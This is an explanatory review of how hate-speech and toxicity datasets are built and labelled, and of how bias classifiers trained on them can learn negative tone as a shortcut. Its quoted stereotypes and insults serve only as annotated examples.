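# Toxicity and bias labels in hate-speech datasets: how they overlap, and what bias detectors learn from them

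## How toxicity, hate speech, negative sentiment and social bias differ

Hate-speech datasets are collections of comments, tweets and forum posts that people called annotators have labeled as hateful or harmless. Researchers use them to train programs that flag abuse. Some also use them to build or test bias detectors, which are programs meant to identify text that expresses prejudice about a social group. This makes some sense, because much abuse is prejudiced. But people can be abusive without being prejudiced and can express prejudice in a friendly tone, so a bias detector trained mostly on abuse may learn to detect abuse instead of prejudice.

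Finding out whether that happens requires distinguishing a text's toxicity, hatefulness, negative tone and social bias. Researchers define each in more than one way.

### Toxicity and hate speech

The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, a free service that gives any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave a discussion. The comment does not have to target a social group, so swearing at a stranger over a parking space qualifies. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, which closes at the end of 2026. They point out that the public definition requires a comment to be both rude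 and likely to make people leave, but the instructions let annotators apply the label for either reason alone.

Language counts as hate speech only if it targets a group. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) defines it as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers pejorative or discriminatory language about people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor, and adds that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. Dataset builders haven't agreed on one either. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse and found that 23 stated no definition, 71 adopted an earlier one and 41 had their own.

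Some researchers treat hate speech as one kind of toxicity. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), for example, classes it as toxicity, along with abusive language and sexual harassment. Even then, a toxicity score is a poor measure of hate speech because most rudeness has nothing to do with group identity. Hartmann and colleagues criticise studies that use the score as a substitute without saying so. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018), Founta, Djouvas and colleagues note that people often find it difficult to tell offensive, aggressive and hateful posts apart consistently.

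### Negative sentiment

Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text, which can be favourable, unfavourable or neutral. A simple way to measure it is to look up each word in a list that human raters have scored. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) uses such a list of 20,000 English words, rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, and counts any score below −0.25 as negative. These scores don't account for whom the words describe or what the writer means by them.

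They conclude that negative sentiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for toxicity. One of their examples, "Muslims are grieving", has a negative tone but attacks nobody. Another, "You are so smart for a woman", is an insult even though it contains a positive word. The two examples also show that negative sentiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for social bias.

### Stereotypes and the meanings of "bias"

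A stereotype is a generalised belief about the members of a group. It may be unflattering, as in "Women are naturally bad at driving", or flattering, as in "Asian people are good at math". *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) gives both examples and uses a distinction from the social sciences to separate stereotypes, which are beliefs, from prejudice, which is a feeling, and discrimination, which is behaviour.

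Social bias is the broader term. For bias detectors, it means a prejudiced belief or preference, expressed or implied in a text, for or against people because of their social group. In *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets*, Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya (2022) define it in nearly those words but label only negative bias, on the ground that only negative bias can harm its targets. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which presents bias tests for Spanish and Catalan question-answering systems, defines social bias as unequal treatment between groups rooted in historical and structural inequalities of power. It likewise restricts stereotyping to negative beliefs. This restriction ties bias to an unfavourable view of the group before anyone trains a classifier.

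The word "bias" has two other common meanings. Classifier bias is a systematic error in a program, rather than prejudice in the text it scores. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's early evaluations, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they contained an identity term, a word that names a social group. Media bias is slant in news, where a report favours one side of a dispute through its wording or choice of facts. A slanted article about tax policy need not mention any social group. A paper on "bias detection" may concern prejudice or slant, while a paper on "bias in hate-speech detection" usually concerns classifier error.

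With social bias in the sense of prejudice, tone and bias can occur in all four combinations:

| | Social bias | No social bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative tone** | "All Asian people are bad drivers", from Sahoo and colleagues | "Muslims are grieving", from Nejadgholi and colleagues |
| **Neutral or positive tone** | "You are so smart for a woman", from Nejadgholi and colleagues | "I am a gay man", from Hartmann and colleagues |

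If every biased text in a dataset were negative and every unbiased text were pleasant, a program that detected only negativity would get a perfect score as a bias detector. Revealing the flaw would take negative texts without bias, such as a text about grieving Muslims, and pleasant-sounding texts with bias, such as backhanded compliments. Sahoo and colleagues also give the sentence about Asian drivers as an example of bias that is negative but neither toxic nor hateful.

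### Hostile and benevolent sexism

Bias can take a favourable tone, and the clearest case is benevolent sexism. In *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*, the psychologists Glick and Fiske (1996) argued that sexism has two components. Hostile sexism is antipathy towards women, while benevolent sexism feels positive to the person who holds it but confines women to stereotyped roles. Both components share the themes of paternalism, gender differentiation and heterosexuality. Under paternalism, the hostile belief is that women require male authority, and the benevolent belief is that men should care for and protect them. Under gender differentiation, the hostile belief is that men are more competent in public life, and the benevolent belief is that women are especially pure and nurturing. Under heterosexuality, the hostile version mixes attraction with a wish to dominate, and the benevolent version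 idealises women as objects of romance.

Several findings support classing benevolent sexism as prejudice. Across six studies with 2,250 respondents, Glick and Fiske found that people who scored high on hostile sexism tended to score high on benevolent sexism too. Simple goodwill towards women should have produced the opposite. Lemonaki and Leman (2017), in *Nasty or nice?*, add that both forms rest on the belief that women are less capable than men and less suited to high-status positions. People are slower, however, to recognise the benevolent form as prejudice. They also describe a 2007 study by Benoit Dardenne and colleagues in which a recruiter's benevolently sexist comments led women to doubt their competence and do worse on a selection task. That result is evidence against the argument that only negative bias can do harm.

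Jha and Mamidi (2017), in *When does a Compliment become Sexist?*, applied the theory to Twitter. They gathered 712 distinct benevolent tweets by searching for phrases such as "smart for a girl" and "like a man". They took hostile tweets from an existing hate-speech dataset and observed that its sexist examples were all hostile. They scored every tweet with sentiment word lists, which classified 86.48% of the hostile tweets as negative, but 83.06% of the benevolent tweets as positive and only 2.77% as negative.

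The contrast comes partly from how Jha and Mamidi built their dataset. They defined a benevolent tweet as one with a subjectively positive sentiment, and some of their search phrases contain positive words, so the percentages cannot show how much of the sexism on Twitter is friendly in tone. The percentages do show that a program that relied on negative tone would miss almost the entire benevolent class. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) raises a related objection to a single sexist-or-not label, which would merge open hostility with paternalistic deference.

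### Whether hate speech is always biased

Sahoo and colleagues hold that some hate speech is not biased. Their example is a comment that calls Donald Trump "the devil" and accuses him of hating Black people, Muslims, gay people and others. Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024), in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, hold instead that hate speech is always biased, though bias is often not hate speech.

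The disagreement over whether hate speech always involves social bias is mostly about definitions. Sahoo and colleagues count any explicit expression of hatred against an individual or a group as hate speech, so hatred of one man for his supposed conduct qualifies even if it involves no belief about a social group. Evans and colleagues use a definition from Founta and colleagues that requires the hatred or insult to be based on an attribute such as race, religion or gender. They define social bias to include derogatory terms and all other abuse that targets people for such attributes. Anything that meets their definition of hate speech therefore also meets their definition of bias, and no dataset could refute this.

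*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) notes that researchers consider sexism a subset of hate speech, and it counts benevolent sexism as sexism. Taken literally, this makes a compliment like "you're smart for a woman" hate speech, which fits badly with any definition that requires hatred.

These choices decide which texts get which label:

- "Asians are good at math" is biased for Evans and colleagues, who explicitly include apparently benevolent beliefs. It falls outside the negative bias that Sahoo and colleagues set out to label.
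- Abuse of liberals or conservatives can count as social bias for Sahoo and colleagues, who have a political category. Evans and colleagues list nine kinds of social characteristic, and political belief is not among them.
- "Islam, unfortunately, is a violent cult" carries a bias label in the dataset that Sahoo and colleagues built. The United Nations excludes remarks about tenets of faith from hate speech, so an annotator who followed its definition could reasonably leave the sentence unmarked.

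Even one team can struggle to separate bias from hate consistently. Sahoo and colleagues gave the bias label to a comment that mocks Trump as a pig, because he stands for a political community, yet their example of hate without bias also attacks Trump. The problem is worse across datasets. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) observes that the same utterance can be toxic in one dataset and non-toxic in another without anyone being inconsistent. Some label overlap, where two labels fall on largely the same texts, may therefore come from the definitions rather than from how people write.

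### How classifiers learn, and how researchers score them

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes. Developers usually train it on labelled texts, without giving it a definition of bias. The program turns each text into numbers, computes a score, compares the score with the label, and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the error. After it has repeated this over thousands of examples, the developers test it on texts they held back. Any feature that helps to reproduce the labels can gain weight, whether or not it belongs to the concept. If nearly all the biased examples are hostile, hostile words will predict the label well in training, and also in testing when the test texts come from the same source. Researchers call this link between hostile words and the label a spurious correlation, because it holds in the data but is not part of what the label means.

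Accuracy, the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly, can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. If 80 of 100 test texts are biased, a program that labels every text biased is 80% accurate, even though it can't tell biased texts from neutral ones. Researchers therefore look at precision, the share of texts assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall, the share of texts in a class that the program assigns to it. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. The program in the example has an F1 of 0.89 on biased texts and 0 on neutral ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

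One of the simpler classifiers that Sahoo and colleagues trained on ToxicBias, their relabelled set of toxic comments, reached an accuracy of 0.84, a macro-F1 of 0.46 and an average recall of 0.50. These scores would be expected from a classifier that puts almost every text in the larger class.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. It does not depend on the cut-off for flagging a text. Researchers can also compute it on chosen subsets to detect classifier bias. For example, if neutral texts that mention Muslims often score higher than biased texts that don't mention them, the AUC for that comparison drops.

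Kappa applies to the annotators. It takes their observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and divides by the most they could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Two annotators who each label 80% of texts as biased would agree on 68% of all texts by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Sahoo and colleagues report a kappa of 64.3 on a scale of 100. Jha and Mamidi report 0.74 for their benevolent tweets, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators. A high kappa means that the annotators applied a common standard, but that standard need not have been social bias. For example, annotators would agree perfectly if they all marked every hostile text as biased and no others.

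## How hate-speech datasets are collected, and why so much of their text is negative

Most social media posts are harmless, which makes abuse hard to collect. Founta and colleagues estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. A random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain between 10 and 300 examples of a given type, and annotators would spend nearly all their time on harmless text. To avoid this, dataset builders search for posts that are likely to be abusive, then ask people to label them.

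In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a review of why hate-speech classifiers do badly on new data, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) write that every existing dataset of hateful or offensive social media posts relied on some search of this kind. Wang and colleagues found a few exceptions among their 135 datasets, such as collections that keep every comment on a platform along with the moderators' decisions. Of the 135, 73 used keyword searches, 26 took comments from pages or accounts that attract hate, 25 took posts from accounts that send it, and 7 used scores from an existing program. Many combined several methods.

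These searches are one reason toxicity labels correlate with negative tone. The wording of the labels is another, and annotators' reactions to tone are probably a third.

### Keywords and accounts

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, began by searching Twitter by hand for common slurs and for words about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. They noted which terms kept appearing in hateful tweets and settled on 17 search terms. The list includes a racial slur and the insult "feminazi", but many of the terms name subjects people argue about, such as "immigrant", "islam terrorism" and "gamergate". It also includes "MKR", short for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. The search returned 136,052 tweets, and they labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and the rest as neither.

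For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Thomas Davidson and three colleagues started with a list from the website Hatebase of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users whose tweets contained these terms and downloaded the users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all. They then drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a term from the list. Even so, the majority label was hate speech for only 5% of the sample, offensive but not hateful for 76%, and neither for about 17%.

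Searching for slurs, insults and heated subjects brings in a lot of negative text, even though neither team selected tweets by tone. Such searches also miss prejudice that avoids those words. A search for "feminazi" and "gamergate" will find few tweets that praise women for being gentle and nurturing. That helps explain why Jha and Mamidi, who took their hostile tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, found only hostile sexism there. Wang and colleagues give the example of antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often rely on coded language about global control instead of slurs. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019) includes an example tweet that accuses immigrants of harming society without any direct insult, and another whose author uses slurs only to tell a personal story.

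One advantage of keyword searches is that they also find harmless text containing the same words. Waseem and Hovy cite a tweet in which someone argues that banning Muslims from entering a country solves nothing. The tweet names a religious group and is part of a heated dispute, but it isn't racist. Examples like this make it harder for a program to succeed by relying on identity terms or signs of an argument.

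The harmless tweets in the Davidson dataset are less useful in this respect. Davidson's team found that the tweets their classifier most confidently placed in the "neither" class had entered the sample because the Hatebase list contains ambiguous words such as "bird" and "charlie". Tweets with a positive tone were also more likely to belong to this class, so tone alone would probably separate many harmless tweets from hate speech.

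Collecting posts from particular accounts may also make the labels reflect the style and favourite subjects of a few people. Nine users wrote all 1,972 of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and Yin and Zubiaga report that two users wrote 65% of its hate speech. The tweets in HatEval, a 2019 dataset about hatred of women and immigrants, came from a wider search that covered the accounts of known haters and their potential victims, as well as neutral words, derogatory words and polarised hashtags. Still, people known as haters have usually expressed their hatred openly, so their accounts are an unlikely place to find politely worded prejudice.

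### Selecting tweets by sentiment

Founta and colleagues selected part of their dataset for negative tone. They collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public feed between 30 March and 9 April 2017, and removed spam, retweets, very short posts and tweets that were not in English. They used the software library TextBlob to score each tweet's polarity from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and counted the words in each tweet that appeared in two lists of offensive terms. They then formed a "boosted" sample of tweets with a polarity below −0.7 and at least one word from those lists. The final dataset of 80,000 tweets consisted of 10,000 boosted tweets (12.5%) and 70,000 random ones.

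Founta and colleagues chose this mixture because a dataset made up only of tweets with known hate words would be biased. But the mixture ties negative tone to the abusive label, because only the boosted tweets had to pass the filter, and these were abusive far more often than the rest. If all 80,000 tweets had passed the filter, the harmless ones would have been as negative as the abusive ones, and tone would have been little help in predicting the label.

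Founta and colleagues compared the 10,000 boosted tweets with 10,000 random ones. About 70% of the judgments on boosted tweets were "abusive", while about 8% of those on random tweets were either "abusive" or "hateful". The published figures are about 35% and 4% because they are shares of all annotations in the comparison, and each sample supplied half of those.

Five annotators judged each of the 80,000 tweets, and 11% of the 400,000 judgments, or 44,000, were "abusive". The boosted tweets received 50,000 judgments, of which 70%, or 35,000, were "abusive". Based on these rounded figures, an estimated four-fifths or so of the dataset's "abusive" judgments concern tweets that were included because they were strongly negative and contained an offensive word. The "hateful" label depends less on this filter. It received 7.5% of all judgments, or 30,000, and at most half of those can concern boosted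 tweets, because only 15,000 of the judgments on boosted tweets were not "abusive".

The filter may also have influenced which labels the dataset has. Founta and colleagues started with seven: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. In a first exploratory round, five annotators judged each of 300 tweets, a third of them boosted. They marked each tweet as "normal", "spam" or "inappropriate", and gave inappropriate tweets one or more of the five abuse labels. In a second round, the researchers collected between 10 and 20 judgments on each of the 88 tweets that annotators had most clearly found inappropriate.

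The annotators now disagreed about the right label for most tweets. They often applied "offensive" and "abusive" to the same tweets, with a correlation of 0.32, and "aggressive" overlapped with both on some measures. They rarely used "cyberbullying", which by definition involves repeated behaviour that a single tweet can't show. Founta and colleagues therefore dropped "cyberbullying" and merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive". They tried each of the three names for the merged label, got similar results, and kept "abusive". They left "hateful" separate because it did not correlate significantly with any other label, although annotators sometimes confused it with the three merged ones. With the four remaining labels, at least four out of five annotators agreed on almost 70% of the 300 tweets.

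Of the 88 tweets in the second round, 92% came from the boosted sample. The researchers therefore relied almost entirely on very negative tweets with offensive words to decide which kinds of abuse people could tell apart. Annotators might have separated rudeness from aggression more consistently in milder text.

### How closely sentiment and toxicity go together

The link between toxicity and negative tone also appears in datasets with no known sentiment filter. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury (2018), in *Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments*, measured it in three collections of comments. They combined three lists of positive and negative words, took the three most positive and three most negative words in each comment, and subtracted the negative total from the positive one. They then calculated how this sentiment score correlated with toxicity:

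| Comments | Number | Measure of toxicity | Correlation with sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Over 880,000 | Severity level from moderation software | −0.24 |
| Wikipedia discussion pages | Over 100,000 | Share of about ten annotators who marked the comment toxic | −0.38 |
| Kaggle competition, also from Wikipedia | About 160,000 | How many of six labels, such as "insult" and "threat", annotators applied | −0.32 |

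A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The negative values mean that more toxic comments tend to contain less favourable words. The strongest correlation in any version of the test was −0.395, for the Wikipedia comments, when Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury gave common words less weight. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common:

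(−0.395)² ≈ 0.16

Even in this case, a linear fit on the sentiment score explained only about 15% of the variation in toxicity. Many comments must therefore be toxic without using especially negative words, or negative without being toxic.

The true correlation between negative sentiment and toxicity may be stronger than the measured one, because the sentiment scores were imprecise. The word lists lacked insults such as "nut job" and "fruitcake", and treated "gay" as positive even when people used it as an insult. Errors like these usually weaken a correlation. The Reddit labels were also imprecise, because the moderation software raised the toxicity level for any mention of sexual body parts, even in a positive sentence. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury suggest that this may explain the lower correlation for Reddit.

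The correlation also depends on how common toxic comments are in the data. In the Kaggle collection, they made up about 10%. Suppose a yes-or-no toxicity label applies to 10% of comments and has a correlation of −0.32 with sentiment. If a dataset builder adds more toxic comments of the same kind until they make up half the data, the correlation strengthens to about −0.49, although the way people write hasn't changed. A search for likely abuse can therefore strengthen the correlation even if it ignores tone.

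All of these figures concern toxicity, so they don't measure how closely negative tone correlates with social bias. They matter for a bias detector only to the extent that its training labels correlate with toxicity.

### Overlapping label definitions

Some of the correlation would remain in a random sample because of what the labels mean. Insults usually use negative language, so a label for insults will apply mostly to negative text. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, collected the definitions behind six datasets. The table shows labels from five of them, along with the merged label from Founta and colleagues. TRAC is an aggression dataset of Facebook comments.

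| Dataset | Label | What qualifies | Must it concern a social group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racist or sexist | Using a slur; attacking, silencing or negatively stereotyping a minority; defending xenophobia or sexism | Yes, but a slur is enough |
| Davidson's team | Hate speech | Expressing hatred, or intending to demean, humiliate or insult | Yes |
| HatEval | Hate speech | Insults, threats, denigration, claims that a group is inferior or prone to crime | Yes, women or immigrants |
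| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | Strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language with profanity | No |
| TRAC | Covert aggression | Indirect attacks, often in insincerely polite words | No |
| Kaggle | Toxic | No definition in the competition's instructions | Not stated |

Most of these definitions involve an unfavourable attitude. Waseem and Hovy count only negative stereotypes, so "Asian people are good at math" would not meet that criterion. Founta and colleagues' definition of "abusive" covers profanity that shows "intense emotion", so a tweet that swears about a late train could qualify. TRAC's "covert aggression" is the exception because it explicitly includes attacks in polite language, though it does not require prejudice.

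The definitions also differ on offensive words. People on Twitter often quote rap lyrics that contain sexist slurs. Waseem and Hovy's criteria cover any tweet that uses a sexist slur, while Davidson's team would call many of these tweets offensive but not hateful. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that differences like this give classifiers essentially different tasks, even when the datasets contain similar text.

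Fortuna and colleagues measured how similar the texts under different labels are. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. They then averaged the numbers for all messages with a given label and measured the distances between the averages. Hate speech in the Davidson dataset was close to hate speech in HatEval, but further from the racism and sexism in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Kaggle's "identity hate" label, which is meant for attacks on social groups, was closer to Kaggle's "insult", "toxic" and "obscene" labels than to hate speech in any other dataset.

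That last result suggests that "identity hate" has a lot in common with general rudeness, but there are other explanations. A Kaggle comment can have several labels, so some of the averages include the same comments. The comments also all come from Wikipedia, where people discuss different things than they do on Twitter. And the labels are not entirely consistent. The five labels other than "toxic" are supposed to be types of toxicity, but Fortuna and colleagues found 301 comments that annotators had marked as insults but not as toxic, and 54 marked "identity hate" but not "toxic".

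*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 datasets with English text published between 2016 and 2023 and found similar problems. The datasets fell into three overlapping groups. Only eleven aimed to capture hate speech itself. Nine covered something narrower, such as misogyny or racism. Ten dealt with hate speech alongside other abuse, or included it as one label under a broader concept such as toxicity. Most builders defined their individual labels but did not document the concept that the whole dataset was supposed to represent. Someone who reuses such a dataset to detect social bias may have to work out from the examples whether its labels track prejudice or hostility.

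### How annotators respond to tone

Annotators may also strengthen the link by marking harsh text as hate speech even when it doesn't fit the definition. Davidson's team tried to prevent this by telling annotators to consider the context and warning them that an offensive word does not necessarily make a tweet hate speech. Some annotators still labelled as hate speech a tweet that called curiosity "a bitch" and another that objected to "Redskins" as the racist name of a sports team. Davidson's team thought these annotators had probably skimmed the tweets and picked out words that looked hateful.

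Verma, Chhaya and Vinay (2020), in *To Target or Not to Target*, found similar cases in a later version of Founta and colleagues' dataset, with about 100,000 tweets. One tweet, in which a user swears and says they are done with Twitter, is labeled "hateful". Another, in which a user says they are done, using the same swear word, is labeled "abusive". Neither mentions a social group, so "hateful" does not fit the definition that annotators received. Other pairs make more sense. A tweet telling "some women" to grow up is labeled "hateful", while a ruder one telling "some people" to grow up is labeled "abusive". On average, only 2.95 of the five annotators agreed on a "hateful" label, compared with 3.53 for "abusive" and 3.90 for "normal".

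Experts can disagree about such cases too. Waseem and Hovy labelled their tweets themselves, then asked a woman studying gender studies to review the labels. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, but 85% of the disagreements were about sexism. One of the disputed tweets called some *My Kitchen Rules* contestants, or perhaps their lemon tarts, "just horrible". Waseem and Hovy considered it sexist and the reviewer did not. Waseem and Hovy may have known context that the tweet does not show, but a program trained on the text is given only a negative remark labelled "sexist".

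This evidence is weaker than the evidence about sampling and definitions, because it consists of examples that researchers happened to notice. Annotators also make the opposite mistake, and Davidson's team found that annotators had missed a tweet about white people needing weapons against "subhuman trash", which is as hostile in tone as any they marked. To measure the effect of tone, researchers would have to show annotators the same claim in friendly and hostile wording, or ask about tone and bias in separate questions.

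### Sampling in recent datasets

Researchers were still collecting data in these ways in 2025. Wang and colleagues describe a dataset from that year consisting of tweets by 15 American political figures. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) describe a larger dataset of hateful and abusive tweets in 15 African languages. They searched by keyword, hashtag, location and account. They asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial terms to use as keywords, and social media influencers asked their followers for more.

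For some languages this did not produce enough abuse. Most of the Hausa tweets in a trial sample were harmless, partly because some keywords are insults in one region and ordinary words in another. "Aboki", for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For Hausa and several other languages, Muhammad and colleagues therefore asked annotators to read a pool of tweets and pick out those that seemed hateful or abusive. Other annotators then labelled the selection. For Twi, a language of Ghana, native speakers gathered all the tweets by hand, using keywords and the accounts of public figures who often post abuse. Only 180 of the 3,901 Twi tweets in the dataset are neutral, so there is very little harmless text of any tone to compare with the abuse.

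Muhammad and colleagues took part of their Swahili data from an existing sentiment dataset and kept only the negative tweets, because those were the ones that might contain hate or abuse. Unlike Founta and colleagues, they filtered everything they took from that source, so any tweets from it that annotators then labelled neutral are also negative in sentiment. A program would have to learn something other than negative tone to tell the hateful tweets from the neutral ones in that part of the data.

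## How a correlation in the data becomes a rule in the classifier

How much a classifier gains from relying on negative tone depends on how common that tone is in both the biased and unbiased examples.

### What training adjusts

A simple classifier multiplies each feature of a text by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the text is biased. Suppose it gives a text with a negative tone a probability of 0.5. If the text is labeled "biased", the training program raises the weights of its features, and if it is labeled "unbiased", the program lowers them. The weight on negative tone therefore grows as long as negative texts are labeled biased more often than the classifier predicts. Neural networks compute their own features from the text, but training also makes them rely more on any feature that helps predict the label.

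*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes a different training method and describes the usual one as "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data". *Against All Likelihood* (2026) says that a model trained the usual way is working exactly as it should, because its task is to reflect the statistics of the data.

Bayes' rule shows how much one feature can tell a classifier. If B means that a text is biased and N that it is negative, the probability that a negative text is biased is:

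P(B | N) = P(N | B) × P(B) / [P(N | B) × P(B) + P(N | not B) × P(not B)]

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of bias given negative tone = odds of bias beforehand × P(N | B) / P(N | not B)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood ratio, is positive if negative tone is more common in biased texts than in unbiased ones, and 0 if it is equally common in both. If tone is the only feature and the classes are the same size, training pushes the classifier's total for each text towards the log-likelihood ratio for that text's tone.

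### An invented example

Suppose that a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 texts, half of them biased, and that 90% of the biased texts are negative, compared with 40% of the unbiased ones.

| Training texts | Negative | Not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Unbiased | 200 | 300 | 500 |

A rule that flags every negative text correctly classifies 450 biased texts and 300 unbiased ones, so it is 75% accurate. The likelihood ratio for negative tone is 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25, and its natural logarithm is about 0.81. For texts that are not negative, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.60, or one sixth, and the logarithm is about −1.79. The absence of negative tone is therefore stronger evidence against bias in this dataset than negative tone is for it. A classifier trained on these texts would need other evidence strong enough to outweigh a sixfold reduction in the odds to flag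 a politely worded prejudice.

The developer then runs the rule on 1,000 new texts. Only 50 are biased, and half of those are negative. Of the other 950, 40% are negative, as before.

| New texts | Negative | Not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Unbiased | 380 | 570 | 950 |

The rule flags 405 texts, of which 25 are biased. Its precision is about 6% and its recall is 50%. Flagging 405 texts at random would give a precision of about 5%, so the rule is barely better than chance.

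Bias was rarer in the new texts than in the training texts, and the biased texts were less negative. If only the rarity of bias had changed, the rule would have flagged 425 texts, 45 of them biased, for a precision of 11% and a recall of 90%. Most of the loss of precision therefore comes from rarity, which would also lower the precision of a classifier that recognised bias by better means. The drop in recall comes entirely from the change in tone.

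### Why the unbiased examples matter

Now suppose that both classes in the training data come from hostile comments, and that 90% of the biased texts and 85% of the unbiased ones are negative. The same rule correctly classifies 450 biased texts and 75 unbiased ones, for an accuracy of 52.5%. The likelihood ratio for negative tone is only 1.06. The biased texts are as negative as before, but sentiment now does little to help a classifier separate them from the unbiased ones. In ToxicBias, the set of relabelled toxic comments from Sahoo and colleagues, both classes do come from hostile comments.

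A developer who wants more harmless examples could easily undo this. Suppose they replace 300 of the 500 unbiased comments with calm, neutral text from another source, of which 10% is negative. The unbiased class now has 170 negative texts from the hostile comments and 30 from the new source, or 40% in total. This is the same share as in the first training set, so the tone rule is 75% accurate again. It correctly classifies 90% of the biased texts and 90% of the calm ones, but only 15% of the unbiased hostile comments. That failure is not visible in the overall score, even though those comments are the best test of whether a program can tell bias from hostility.

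The new text will probably differ from the comments in subject, length and format as well, and a classifier can use any of these differences. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) studied about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and found that 58% of the non-toxic ones were about matters specific to Wikipedia, such as editing and deleting articles. When they trained a classifier only on comments about these subjects, it often labelled harmless tweets toxic, apparently because the tweets did not resemble talk about Wikipedia.

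They then trained on the whole collection without those 58% of harmless comments and tested the classifier on tweets. It caught 67% of hateful tweets, up from 62%; 30% of sexist tweets, up from 26%; and 40% of racist tweets, up from 35%. Accuracy on harmless tweets also rose slightly, from 96% to 97%, and the macro-F1 on Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.89. Removing harmless examples at random had improved the detection of abuse but also caused more false alarms, so the gain here probably came from the change of subject matter. The gain was small, and the classifier still missed most of the sexist and racist tweets.

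In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect diseases in chest X-rays, using images from one hospital dataset or from two. They divided the test images into four groups, by dataset and by whether the disease was present, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the groups. Adding the second dataset lowered this accuracy in 43% of the 108 comparisons, even though half the groups came from that dataset.

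The sources often differed in how common the disease was, and this caused the problem. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another, so a classifier that recognised the source could use it to guess the diagnosis. In 37 of the 47 comparisons that got worse, accuracy rose on images where that guess would be right and fell on the others. Discarding images until the disease was equally common in both sources did not always solve the problem. The same thing can happen with comments whenever one source supplies most of a class. A classifier learns whatever separates biased examples from unbiased ones, so the unbiased examples matter as much as the biased ones.

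### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule like the one about tone a shortcut, meaning that it works on test data that resemble the training data but fails under other conditions. As an example, they trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, size or position, but it used position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout and no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

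Nothing in the training pictures favored a rule based on shape, and testing the network on more pictures of the same kind could not have shown which rule it was using. Similarly, testing a classifier on held-out texts from the hate-speech dataset it was trained on cannot show whether it relies on tone.

When several features predict a label, a network tends to learn the easy ones first. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how often it matches the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract and use it). Tone is probably highly available, since single words often reveal it. The bias in "You are so smart for a woman" is harder to detect because a model has to connect the praise with the low expectation that "for a woman" implies. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the most common measure of training error also makes networks more likely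 to stop learning once they have found a simple rule that works.

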